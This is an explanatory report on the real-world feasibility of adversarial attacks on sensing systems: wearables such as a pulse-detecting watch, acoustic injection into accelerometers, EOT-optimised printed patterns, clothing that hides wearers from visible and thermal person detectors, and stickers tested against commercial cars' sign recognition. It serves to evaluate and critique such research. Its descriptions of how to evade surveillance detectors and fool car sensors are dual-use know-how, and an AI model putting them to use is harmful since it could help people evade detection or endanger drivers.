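# The real-world feasibility of adversarial attacks on deployed sensors and wearable devices

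## How attacks on sensing systems are defined and tested

An adversarial attack on a sensing system is a deliberate change to what the system measures, intended to make its machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Such models can identify a stop sign from pixels, walking from a few seconds of wrist movement, or a pulse rate from changes in reflected light. They run in cars, phones, watches, headsets and hospital monitors, and some of their outputs trigger braking, an alarm or a phone call.

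Research on adversarial attacks began with targets other than sensors. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists spam filters among the early targets, in 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013. A spammer supplies the filter's input directly by writing the message. An attacker outside a smartwatch does not have this direct control, because the input comes from the watch's sensors. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that all earlier work on neural networks had assumed an attacker who feeds data straight into the model. Some work on medical sensors still made this assumption in 2026.

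This report covers false sensor readings and the wrong decisions that follow from them. Eavesdropping, such as using a phone's motion sensor to pick up speech, is a different problem. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish changing the values a system processes from inferring them. The defences also differ. Encryption hides a reading from an eavesdropper, but it doesn't help if the reading was already false when it was encrypted.

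### One reading, from the wrist to the emergency call

Google's Pixel Watch has a feature called Loss of Pulse Detection, which calls emergency services if the wearer's pulse stops and they do not respond. It is a convenient example because Google has described most of the steps.

With each heartbeat, the small blood vessels under the watch expand and contract. LEDs on the back of the watch shine green and infrared light into the skin, and photodiodes detect the light that blood and tissue scatter back. This method is called photoplethysmography (PPG). The photodiode is a transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. The watch also has an accelerometer. In the common capacitive type, acceleration shifts a tiny mass on springs, which changes a voltage.

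That voltage is weak and noisy. In a typical sensor, an amplifier enlarges it, a filter removes frequencies outside the range of interest, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples the result at intervals and records each sample as a number. *SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020), a survey of analogue sensor security, models each stage as a function, xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ), where xᵢ is the signal entering stage i and nᵢ is the noise added there. An attacker adds a further term to the noise at one or more stages. The survey describes a "chain of blind trust" in which no stage checks whether its input is genuine, so a false signal that enters early comes out as an ordinary number.

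Software then processes the samples in time windows, which are short runs of consecutive samples, because a single sample carries no information about a pulse. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe three gates. The first checks for a sudden large drop in the pulsing part of the green signal while the accelerometer shows stillness. The second is a neural network that uses PPG and accelerometer data to estimate the probability that the pulse has just disappeared. For the third, the watch turns on additional LEDs and photodiodes, with different settings, to look for a weak pulse that the ordinary measurement missed.

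The wearer sees nothing until all three gates have passed. According to Google's user instructions, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the watch then vibrates and shows a full-screen check-in for 15 seconds. A tap, a movement or a detected pulse clears it. Otherwise, the watch plays a loud sound and starts a 20-second countdown, which the wearer can stop by pressing cancel but not by moving the wrist. If the wearer doesn't cancel, the watch attempts the call, with an automated message and an approximate location.

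### Where an attacker could intervene

Someone can change the scene, meaning the thing the sensor measures, without tampering with the sensor. Yan and colleagues give the example of pointing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor, which then correctly measures the air around it but gives the wrong temperature for the room. Putting a printed pattern on a road sign also changes the scene. Google's engineers did the same to collect training data on cardiac arrest without waiting for real cases, using a pneumatic tourniquet to temporarily cut off blood flow to volunteers' arms. The method worked, and it also shows how close someone may have to get to the wearer to change what a device measures.

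Attackers can also target the sensor hardware. In signal injection, they use sound, light or radio waves to make a sensor report something that did not happen. These signals are often out-of-band, meaning that the sensor responds to them although it was not designed to measure them. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) used sound to move the mass inside accelerometers. They assumed an attacker who could neither touch the sensor nor access its digitised output.

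An attacker can also target the radio or network link. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a test set for attacks on connected medical devices, the attacker sits between a bedside sensor and the clinical record and can read and alter samples in transit. In the hardest version, the attacker controls both the heart's electrical trace and the pulse signal and replays the same earlier stretch of recording into both, so that they still agree. The last target is the software. *ROAST* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process vital signs, assumes that the attacker has gained write access to the path between sensor and app through a Bluetooth flaw, insecure intermediate software or malware. It also assumes a compromised smartphone, from which the attacker reads the patient's other data to keep the false values plausible.

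Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observe that cryptography can protect digital messages from tampering on the link, but nothing comparable can authenticate the analogue measurement itself. An attacker on the link or in the software can write numbers directly, while one in the scene or near the sensor can only use light, sound, heat or pressure to make the device produce suitable numbers.

### The formal definition, and what it takes for granted

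Let x be the input to a model, such as an image or a window of samples, and let f(x) be the model's output, which is correct. An adversarial example is an altered input x + d for which

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the change to ε, where the double bars stand for some measure of size. Kurakin and colleagues measured size as the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, and in their photographic experiments ε was at most 16, which a viewer perceives as slight noise, if at all. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer, t, so the first condition becomes f(x + d) = t.

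Finding d is easy for someone who has the model. Let J be the cost function, the quantity that training pushes down and that is high when the model is wrong. The gradient of J gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the cost fastest. The simplest method moves all pixels at once by ε in their respective directions:

x + d = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)), where y is the correct answer.

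In a digital test on 50,000 images, even the smallest ε that Kurakin and colleagues tried halved an image classifier's accuracy. Taking several small steps instead of one made subtler changes to the images and, at low ε, caused more classifier errors.

All of this takes for granted that the attacker sets every entry of d. For an attacker outside the device it helps to write the input as x = S(w), where w is the state of the world and S is the whole sensing chain. The attacker adds a physical signal a, the chain produces S(w, a), and the change that reaches the model is

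d = S(w, a) − S(w).

So the attacker can make only the changes that some physical signal can produce through that chain, and must choose the signal without knowing exactly what w will be. Timing the signal is also difficult because the attacker neither knows nor controls when the converter takes its samples, although Trippel and colleagues could shift the phase of their sound. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that digital attacks, which alter a model's input, are difficult to carry out in the real world, though digital methods remain the basis for physical ones.

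It is also odd to assume that an attacker has full write access but makes only small changes (a tiny d). A person who can overwrite a heart-rate stream could send a flat line or last week's recording. Small changes are worth the trouble only if a clinician or an anomaly detector would notice large ones. A digital test on stored heart data therefore measures how sensitive the model is. It measures how dangerous an attack would be only if someone has already broken in, and does not show that anyone can break in.

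### Four grades of evidence

Experiments differ in how much of the sensing chain the attack has to get through, and who carries it out.

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital test | Researchers alter stored data or simulate the physical step | *ROAST* altered glucose, pacemaker-rate and heart-rate values from patient datasets |
| Physical laboratory test | A real sensor records a real attack, but the model or device is the researchers' own | Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone |
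| Commercial-device test | Researchers physically attack a product that people can buy | Trippel and colleagues used sound to add false steps to a Fitbit |
| Field evidence | Someone other than researchers attacks a system in ordinary use, and a record exists | NIST cites more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks in late 2020 |

Kurakin and colleagues took their photographs by hand, in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. For the average case, they drew 102 images at random for each setting and counted each image as one attempt. The attacker knew the model completely. They defined the destruction rate as the share of altered images that fooled the model in digital form but no longer did after being printed and photographed. A large fraction still fooled the model, although the researchers had done nothing to make the alterations withstand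 this process, so they treated their result as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could do. That is fair, but photographing a page from roughly straight on is a mild test of physical conditions.

An attack's digital ranking is a poor guide to how dangerous it is in the physical world, even when the physical object is flat paper. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports tests of altered ballots on four models, both in digital form and after printing and scanning. The best digital attacks limited either the largest change to any pixel or the square root of the summed squared changes. After printing, an attack that limited the sum of all changes did best against three of the four models. Attacks whose printed noise closely matched the digital noise were no more successful than others.

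Attackers can compute an attack digitally and apply it physically, and the grade depends on where they apply it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of attack: those computed and applied digitally; those computed digitally and then printed, which is current practice for physical attacks; and those made with its own method, which are both computed and applied physically.

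A higher grade does not always mean a more sophisticated attack. The Fitbit test used a $5 speaker to produce 3,000 false steps an hour on a real product, but it required no computed d because the device simply counted false movement as steps. The ID.me figure counts attempts, not successes, by people who wore masks or showed deepfakes, or pictures and videos of somebody else. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man passed the service's checks in various wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These are evasions by NIST's definition, but they are very different from an imperceptible change to each pixel. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that nobody had openly used out-of-band signal injection outside a laboratory.

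### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST uses "grey-box" for everything in between. White-box tests deliberately assume an attacker with extensive knowledge, to show how a system performs in the worst case.

Black-box attackers can work by trial and error. Some methods need the model's confidence scores and others need only its final answer, and recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That is few for an online image service, but each query to a watch is a physical trial that may reveal only whether an alert appeared, so that many could take days. The attacker can run these trials at home on a purchased copy of the device. Trippel and colleagues tested two units of each of 20 accelerometer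 models, and the two units of a model always behaved alike.

The label "white-box" also needs to specify which part of the system the attacker knows about. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply it to the sensor in *SoK*, a later survey with the same short title as that of Yan and colleagues. They count an attack that depends on the sensor's resonant frequency as white-box, even if the attacker doesn't know what model processes the sensor's output.

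A black-box attacker's other option is to exploit transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and uses the result against the real target. According to NIST, this works because models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping boundaries between categories. How well an example transfers depends on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

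To work against a sensor, a transferred adversarial example has to survive both the change of model and the physical step. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) gives some idea of how much the physical step weakens attacks, again with printed and scanned images. Going from digital to printed form raised robustness, the share of altered inputs that a model still classifies correctly, by about 4 percentage points against one white-box attack and by 39.6 points against Square Attack, a query-based black-box method. Every model was still somewhat vulnerable to transferred examples in print.

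### A fooled model and a fooled product

An attack succeeds at the model level when the model gives the wrong output on one input, and at the system level when the whole product does the wrong thing. The Pixel Watch shows how much the two can differ. Shah and Sunshine report that in one clinical study, the watch's check-in before an emergency call appeared 16 times, and responsive wearers cleared it 15 times. These were accidental triggers, not attacks, but an attacker who wanted to cause a false emergency call would also face a conscious wearer who could press a button to stop it.

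Preventing a genuine call would be easier for an attacker, at least in theory, because every gate must pass before the watch places a call, and the attacker needs to make only one fail. This is inferred from the design; the Google studies measured accidental errors and did not test attacks on the watch.

An attack success rate can be measured per frame, per time window or per task, and a reader cannot convert one rate into another without knowing the rule the product uses to act on the model's outputs. Suppose an attack fools a model in 80% of windows, but the product acts only after five wrong windows in a row. If windows fail independently, the attack would succeed in about 33% of five-window runs (0.8⁵). If the attack fools the model in only 10% of windows, but one wrong window in ten is enough to cause harm, it would succeed in about 65% of ten-window runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, a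 steady attack tends to make neighbouring windows fail together, which raises the first figure towards 80% and lowers the second towards 10%.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that hiding a person from a camera in one frame may achieve little if the tracking software finds the same person again moments later, whereas a less impressive attack that attaches the wrong identity for minutes could matter more. Similarly, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks with over 70% misdetection that failed to affect the full driving system.

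The rest of the system can also worsen the effect of false sensor readings. Xiao and colleagues discuss products that use sensor readings to correct their own behaviour. Most of the rapid oscillation that sound induces in a gyroscope has little effect on flight controllers, but a camera stabiliser with a false gyroscope signal compensates for movement that never happened and so shakes the camera. Because a gyroscope measures the rate of turning, the software has to add up its readings to get a heading, so a small false rate that persists causes a steadily growing error in direction.

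## Printed patterns and clothing that fool cameras

An attacker can try to fool someone else's camera by placing a printed pattern in the scene, on paper, an object or clothing. Software first optimises the pattern as a digital image against a model. What that model receives through the camera also depends on the printer, the lighting, the camera's distance and angle and, on clothing, the folds of the cloth, and the attacker controls few of these.

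### Designing for conditions the attacker cannot know

The usual answer is to simulate many possible conditions and look for a pattern that works on average across them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation (EOT). It runs in a loop:

1. The software draws random conditions: a rotation, a size in the frame (which stands for distance), a brightness, some camera noise and some error in the printed colours.
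2. It applies them to the current pattern. For a solid object or a garment, it wraps the pattern around a 3D model and renders a view.
3. It feeds the resulting images to the target model and traces the gradient back through the simulated conditions to the colours of the pattern.
4. It changes those colours slightly and starts again with new conditions.

A pattern on clothing must still work when the fabric deforms or the fit varies. An earlier camouflage design smoothly warped the simulated cloth to imitate this deformation. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also shifted the pattern at random over the simulated body, because tailoring is inexact and bodies differ. Many attacks penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

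Let x be the original pattern, x′ the altered one, and t the wrong answer the attacker wants. Let g be one set of conditions, drawn from a distribution G. EOT looks for the x′ that maximises

E over g∼G of [ log P(t | g(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(g(x′)) − LAB(g(x))‖ ].

E is the average over draws. The first term rises as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and the logarithm makes it fall steeply for any view in which the model gives that answer a probability near zero. The second term measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same conditions. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives those differences. If the aim is to hide a person, the first term changes so that the software lowers the detector's confidence that anyone is there.

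A hypothetical example shows why the average matters. Suppose a camera is equally likely to see a pattern from any of three angles, and two candidate patterns look equally odd to a person, so the second term cancels out.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong answer at 0° | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| At 30° | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| At 60° | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Average of the logarithms | −2.31 | −0.52 |

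Pattern A is nearly perfect from the front, so an attack optimized only for that view would select it. EOT selects B because its score, −0.52, is higher. If the camera instead sees the pattern from the front 90% of the time and from each of the other angles 5% of the time, A scores −0.35 and B scores −0.38, so EOT would select A. EOT optimizes a pattern for the conditions its designer put into G, in the proportions the designer chose, so the pattern may fail if the real camera is mounted somewhere else.

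Athalye and colleagues found that the more conditions a pattern must withstand, the larger the change it generally needs. In the laboratory, they tested two 3D-printed objects against a standard image classifier that they knew completely, taking 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball as espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. They had also made 200 such objects in simulation, with an average success rate of 83.4% per view, though some did much worse.

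In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) used digital tests to compare how much each part of the method contributes. They rebuilt real scenes as 3D models from photographs, attached patches to objects in them and varied the camera position. Without EOT, a patch almost never worked from views other than the one it was optimised for. Most of the improvement came from simulating changes in perspective, rotation, position and size, while simulating only blur, noise and compression brought almost none. The penalty for unprintable colours also made little difference, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit because the patches were never printed.

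### Flat paper: the ballot study

Printing alone can undo an attack, even when the page is flat and the scanner is fixed. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* reports an unusually large test, in which researchers printed and scanned 144,000 altered images of ballot bubbles. They assumed an attacker who knows the model, has compromised a ballot printer, and adds noise too faint for a voter to notice. Six election-security experts judged how faint the noise had to be. The four target models were the researchers' own, and no US election uses them. The researchers optimised the attacks on the digital images alone, without simulating the printer.

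The two attacks that ranked highest digitally each reduced ResNet-20, a small neural network, to 0% accuracy. After the altered bubbles were printed and scanned, and the scans automatically cleaned up, the same network read between 98% and 100% of them correctly. Even the attack that worked best in print against most of the models, which limits the sum of all changes, left ResNet-20 at 97.1% accuracy. But that attack held CaiT, a much larger model, to about 50% both on screen and on paper. Accuracy near 50% often means that a model reads every blank bubble as filled while still reading the filled ones correctly, an error that would be very useful to someone attacking an election.

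The researchers used three measures of how closely the printed noise matched the original, and none predicted whether an attack would succeed. On two of them, the closest match came from an attack that changes a single pixel, because so small a change is easy to copy, but that attack had almost no effect in print. Success depends on whether the part of the noise that affects the model's decision survives printing, and a general measure of similarity cannot isolate that part.

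The same study calculates how many ballots an attacker would need to tamper with. Suppose candidate B has a share p of the vote and leads A by Δ. A tampered ballot counts for A if the voter chose A or left the race blank. If the voter chose B, the ballot appears to have two marks and officials discard it. The expected result flips once the share of tampered ballots exceeds Δ/(1 + Δ − p). With B on 50% and A on 49%, that is 0.01/0.51, or about 2% of ballots, plus a margin for chance. Few studies of printed patterns attempt a calculation for the whole system. However, this one assumes that the noise works on every tampered ballot, and the measurements on ResNet-20 show that this can be far from true.

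### Distance and angle

To check their reconstructed scenes, Yuan and Zhang also ran a physical laboratory test with printed patches on seven objects, including a laptop, a book and three road signs. They took about 305 photographs per scene and had complete knowledge of the target classifier. The table gives the share of photographs in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Under 15° off-centre | 15–45° | Over 45° |
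|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1–3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| 3 m or more | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

The overall success rate was 45.26%. Success dropped sharply beyond three metres and was almost zero at close range and a steep angle. The 66.89% in the middle row doesn't fit a simple pattern of success falling as the angle gets steeper, so the individual cells warrant some caution.

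Many evaluations use a shortcut, stretching the flat patch to suit a viewing angle and pasting it into a picture. For the close, steep views, this method predicted 59.85% success, but the real patch achieved only 0.19%. The method's overall prediction of 51.72% seems accurate only because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The reconstructed scenes were accurate for the steep views, but they also overestimated the attack's success beyond three metres and nearly head-on, predicting 42.17% against a real 24.70%.

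### Clothes that hide the wearer from a detector

A pattern that covers a shirt and trousers is larger than a patch on a T-shirt, which faces only one way, and it works from more directions. Zhang and colleagues used such clothes to test nine published defences, all protecting the same research model, a person detector called Faster R-CNN. Some defences mask suspicious regions of the image, and others suppress unusually strong signals inside the network. One adds a protective frame to the image, and another, adversarial training, trains the detector on attacked examples.

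Their first set of clothes, designed against the unprotected detector, hid the wearer from it in 96.09% of video frames but from the adversarially trained version in only 5.47%. The researchers then optimised a new pattern against three versions at once: unprotected, adversarially trained, and protected by one of the signal-damping methods. The new set hid the wearer in 64.84% of frames against adversarial training, the strongest of the nine defences, and in 69.53% to 98.44% against the rest. Seven of the nine defences were not used in designing the pattern, and two of those seven made no measurable difference.

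The physical test used only two actors, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall, who turned in circles in front of a camera at a standard distance of four metres. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests about 128 frames per condition. Neighbouring frames of one turning person are hardly independent trials. From the front, the clothes beat every defence in more than 80% of frames. They were weakest from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. Most defences also did better as the distance grew, although the clothes' average success rate over all angles stayed above 20% throughout.

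As with the ballots, the digital ranking did not hold in physical tests. A defence called Jedi performed best against this pattern in simulation but came fifth of nine against the real clothes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its digital result was due to unrealistic rendering.

Newer designs reportedly work from a wider range of viewing angles. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success above 90% at most angles around a full circle, while the success of an earlier camouflage pattern varied widely with angle and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The comparison with ordinary camouflage matters because detectors sometimes miss people in normal clothes too.

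### Thermal cameras

Printed ink does little to a thermal camera, which records heat. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* instead describes a coat with patches of insulating material fixed inside. The coat looks ordinary to the eye, but in a thermal image the patches appear as a pattern of dark squares. Software optimised their positions and orientations using simulations that included changes in temperature and small shifts of the patches as the wearer moves.

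In this physical laboratory test, eight volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from a thermal camera, and the researchers sampled 6,000 images from 100 videos. The target was YOLOv9, a public detector that the researchers had tuned on thermal images and knew in full detail. It missed people wearing the optimised coat in 80.11% of indoor images and 76.85% of outdoor ones. The controls make these results more credible than most. Indoors, the detector missed people in 26.53% of images with the same patches in random positions, and in 7.12% with ordinary clothing. Most of the effect therefore comes from the arrangement of the patches, and a smaller part from insulation alone.

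The coat's performance fell quickly beyond eight metres. Above about 30 °C, the patches approach body temperature and the pattern fades. Crossing the arms cut success among standing volunteers from 81.06% to 60.79%, because the arms cover the front of the coat. The pattern also transferred poorly to detectors it was not designed for, with success rates of 50.11% against a close relative of YOLOv9 and 18.55% against DINO, which has a different design. Optimising the pattern against three detectors together raised these rates to 68.33% and 57.29%.

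Clothing can fool camera systems that combine visible light and heat, although these should be harder to fool because the two channels respond to different things. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, attacked such systems with clothes made partly of printed fabric and partly of aluminium film. Each spot could be only fabric or film, so the software had to choose the colours and the placement of the film together. Against detectors that combine the channels in four different ways, the average success rate was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% with real clothes.

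Comparing these percentages across studies is risky because the studies used different detection thresholds. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the researchers choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5, Zhu and colleagues 0.6, and the thermal-coat study 0.7. A higher threshold makes it easier for an attack to "hide" someone, as the thermal-coat study's digital tests confirmed, so results of 77% at one threshold and 71% at another do not show which clothing is better.

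### From a missed detection to a blind surveillance system

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black T-shirt that reveals a hidden pattern within 50 seconds when the wearer switches on heating pads. The researchers report success above 80% in places such as a lift, a street and a shopping centre. They filmed with their own camera and ran the video through research detectors they had tuned themselves, so this was a physical laboratory test in a realistic setting, not a test of a deployed surveillance system. The shirt worked against visible-light detection up to about 30 metres and within a viewing angle of 35°, which a person walking past a fixed camera would soon leave.

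In their review, Dela Cruz and colleagues question the value of hiding someone for a single frame. They ask for evidence of whether an attack persists over time, whether it works across visible and thermal channels together, and how it affects the whole chain of detection, tracking and identification. They divide evaluation into five successive stages: digital tests, short-range laboratory tests, tests with different distances and cameras, tests of persistence over time, and tests on combined sensors with attacks that the wearer can switch on. They find that most papers cover only the early stages.

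The clothing studies above fit this description unevenly. Zhu and colleagues target combined sensors, and the thermal-coat study varies distance, weather and posture. It also tested the coat over five hours, during which the success rate fell from 83.17% to 77.83%, but that measures how well the material lasts, not whether a tracker loses the wearer. All of these studies calculate success rates by counting people in separate images. Averaging over a full turn hides the moments when a tracker could recover the wearer, such as the side views in which the clothes of Zhang and colleagues did worst.

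Adversarial clothes also lose their effect as detectors change. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, included photographs of people in older adversarial T-shirts among their test images. All eleven current models detected the person in at least 95% of these photographs, so the researchers used them as ordinary pictures of people.

### What "physical" means in a title

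The same study uses the word "physical" for attacks with patches that the researchers never printed. Liang and colleagues compared six object detectors with five small vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and return the location of the requested object. The attacker knew each model completely, and the software optimised a separate patch for each, with EOT and a penalty for unprintable colours. The researchers pasted these patches into stored photographs. They write that "physical" here "represents the threat model rather than the evaluation medium", and they list the lack of printed tests among their limitations.

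This is a digital test by the definitions used here, and it simulated only mild conditions, with rotations of up to 20° and brightness changes of up to 10%. The researchers were careful not to count simply blocking the view as a successful attack. They first covered the same part of each person with a plain grey square and, of the 331 images, kept only those in which the model still found the person. In the remaining cases, the patches defeated the vision-language models 9.2% to 57.7% of the time and the detectors 18.2% to 78.3% of the time. Some models reported nobody, while others drew a box in the wrong place with high confidence, which is harder for the rest of a system to detect. Rewording the request without changing the patch cut one model's failure rate from 57.7% to 28.0%.

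None of this gives a success rate for a printed patch. At steep viewing angles, Yuan and Zhang found that patches pasted into images seemed to work while real ones did not, so a guess based on pasted patches could be badly wrong. When an abstract describes an attack as "physical", readers have to check whether the study used a printed patch and a real camera.

### Why clothing results say little about worn devices

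In all the clothing studies, the wearer is the attacker and the camera belongs to someone else. The attacker chooses the clothes, can keep their arms uncrossed to keep the pattern visible, and succeeds if the detector fails to detect them. In an attack on a worn device, the wearer is the victim, and the attacker has to get a false signal into a sensor on another person's body.

A printed pattern cannot affect a watch that measures movement and pulse, because neither an accelerometer nor a PPG sensor pressed against the skin forms an image of the surroundings. Camera glasses do, so a pattern, some text or a sticker in front of the wearer could affect them. But the camera moves with the victim's head, and the attacker needs the glasses to give a particular wrong answer, which is a different task from preventing a person from being detected. An 80% success rate for an insulated coat therefore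 does not estimate the risk to either device.

EOT works for any sensor whose physical behaviour an attacker can simulate well enough, but the numerical results of the clothing studies are harder to apply to other sensors. For a wrist-worn accelerometer, G would have to cover how people swing their arms, how tightly they fasten the strap and when the device takes its samples, none of which the clothing studies measured.

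## Tests of adversarial road signs on commercial cars

The clothing studies all targeted research models. Researchers have also tested printed patterns for road signs on commercial cars, because many cars have a front camera that reads signs and displays them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of such a system in 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there, and other attacks make it mistake one sign for another. Researchers cannot inspect the recognition model in a commercial car, so they have to design the pattern on a substitute model, and it must then also work on the car.

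### An early test on one production car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a car misread speed limits. They trained their own classifiers on photographs of German signs and designed the patterns using expectation over transformation, with changes only in shades of grey so that they might pass for wear. They initially guessed that fewer than 5% of the patterns would also fool the car. To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and tested the photographs on a classifier not used in the design. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of usable views, and the researchers chose by hand which ones to print.

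They then drove a production car around a test track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, recording the sign system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. All the printed signs had already passed the screening, so the 40% is a poor guide to how often an unscreened pattern would work. It also includes signs that unintentionally froze the system for about a minute. When the car showed nothing, the researchers counted the attack as a failure, although that would be a success for an attack meant to hide a sign.

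### Three published attacks on four newer cars

Wang and colleagues found only two later papers that had tested hiding or appearing attacks on a commercial car, and each used a single car model. They chose three hiding attacks, RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), all of which had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. Against research models, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

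The three attacks used stickers on a stop sign and on a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers designed each attack on two substitute models: YOLO v5, which finds objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model years. The paper lists five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but does not name the four that were tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks, two substitute models and five pairs give 30 combinations.

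Each attempt was one full drive past the sign. It succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The researchers drove each combination three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars displayed unaltered signs correctly in every run.

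| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Commercial cars, designed on YOLO v5 | Commercial cars, designed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 0 of 15 drives | 3 of 15 drives |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 15 drives | 0 of 15 drives |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 15 drives | 0 of 15 drives |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three drives, both against the stop sign on the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates measure different things, because researchers generally count frames in sign attacks, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

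The published success rates poorly predicted how the attacks would perform on individual cars. FTE had the highest rate, and its paper had reported success on a commercial car, but it failed in all 30 drives. RP₂ had the lowest rate but fooled one car every time. That car was easier to fool than the research models had been. Wang and colleagues speculate that its maker tuned the system to avoid false alarms or that the car uses an older model. No attack affected how that car read speed limits.

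### Cars that remember a sign

During the tests, the researchers noticed that a stop sign stayed on one car's display until the car had passed it. They then parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Their displays kept showing a stop sign until the car reached that spot, or showed a speed limit when the car got there, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait.

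The car stores the type and position of a sign it has detected until it has passed the place, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for three seconds at most. Because a single detection puts a sign in the car's memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

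Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed in the rooftop tests. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. At least some of the patterns must have failed because they transferred badly from the substitute models. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim.

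### From success per frame to success per sign

The researchers also worked out how memory changes an attack's success rate. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest view that puts a sign in memory. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) detection moments. The researchers divide the distance into n equal stretches and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack succeeds. Their estimates of success per sign are

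SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(m/n) for a hiding attack, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n) for an appearing attack.

The exponent m/n is the number of detection moments in each stretch. SysHA is the product of the chances that the sign stays hidden at each moment. SysAA is one minus the chance that the fake sign fails at every moment.

In a simplified case with ten independent detection moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of success, because it must work at all ten. A fake sign that works only 10% of the time at each moment is almost twice as likely to succeed, with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, because it has to work only once.

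As with neighbouring time windows, real detection moments tend to go the same way, which moves both results back towards 90% and 10%.

A hiding attack's chance of success also depends on the car's speed. A car that can see a sign for 30 metres has it in view for about 2.2 seconds at 30 mph, or ten moments if memory takes 0.22 seconds to form. At 5 mph, the sign is in view for over 13 seconds, or 60 moments, and the attack's chance of success falls to about 0.2%. By this formula, hiding attacks were much harder in the slow rooftop drives than they would be in ordinary driving. The real difference must be smaller, because successive views at 5 mph are nearly identical.

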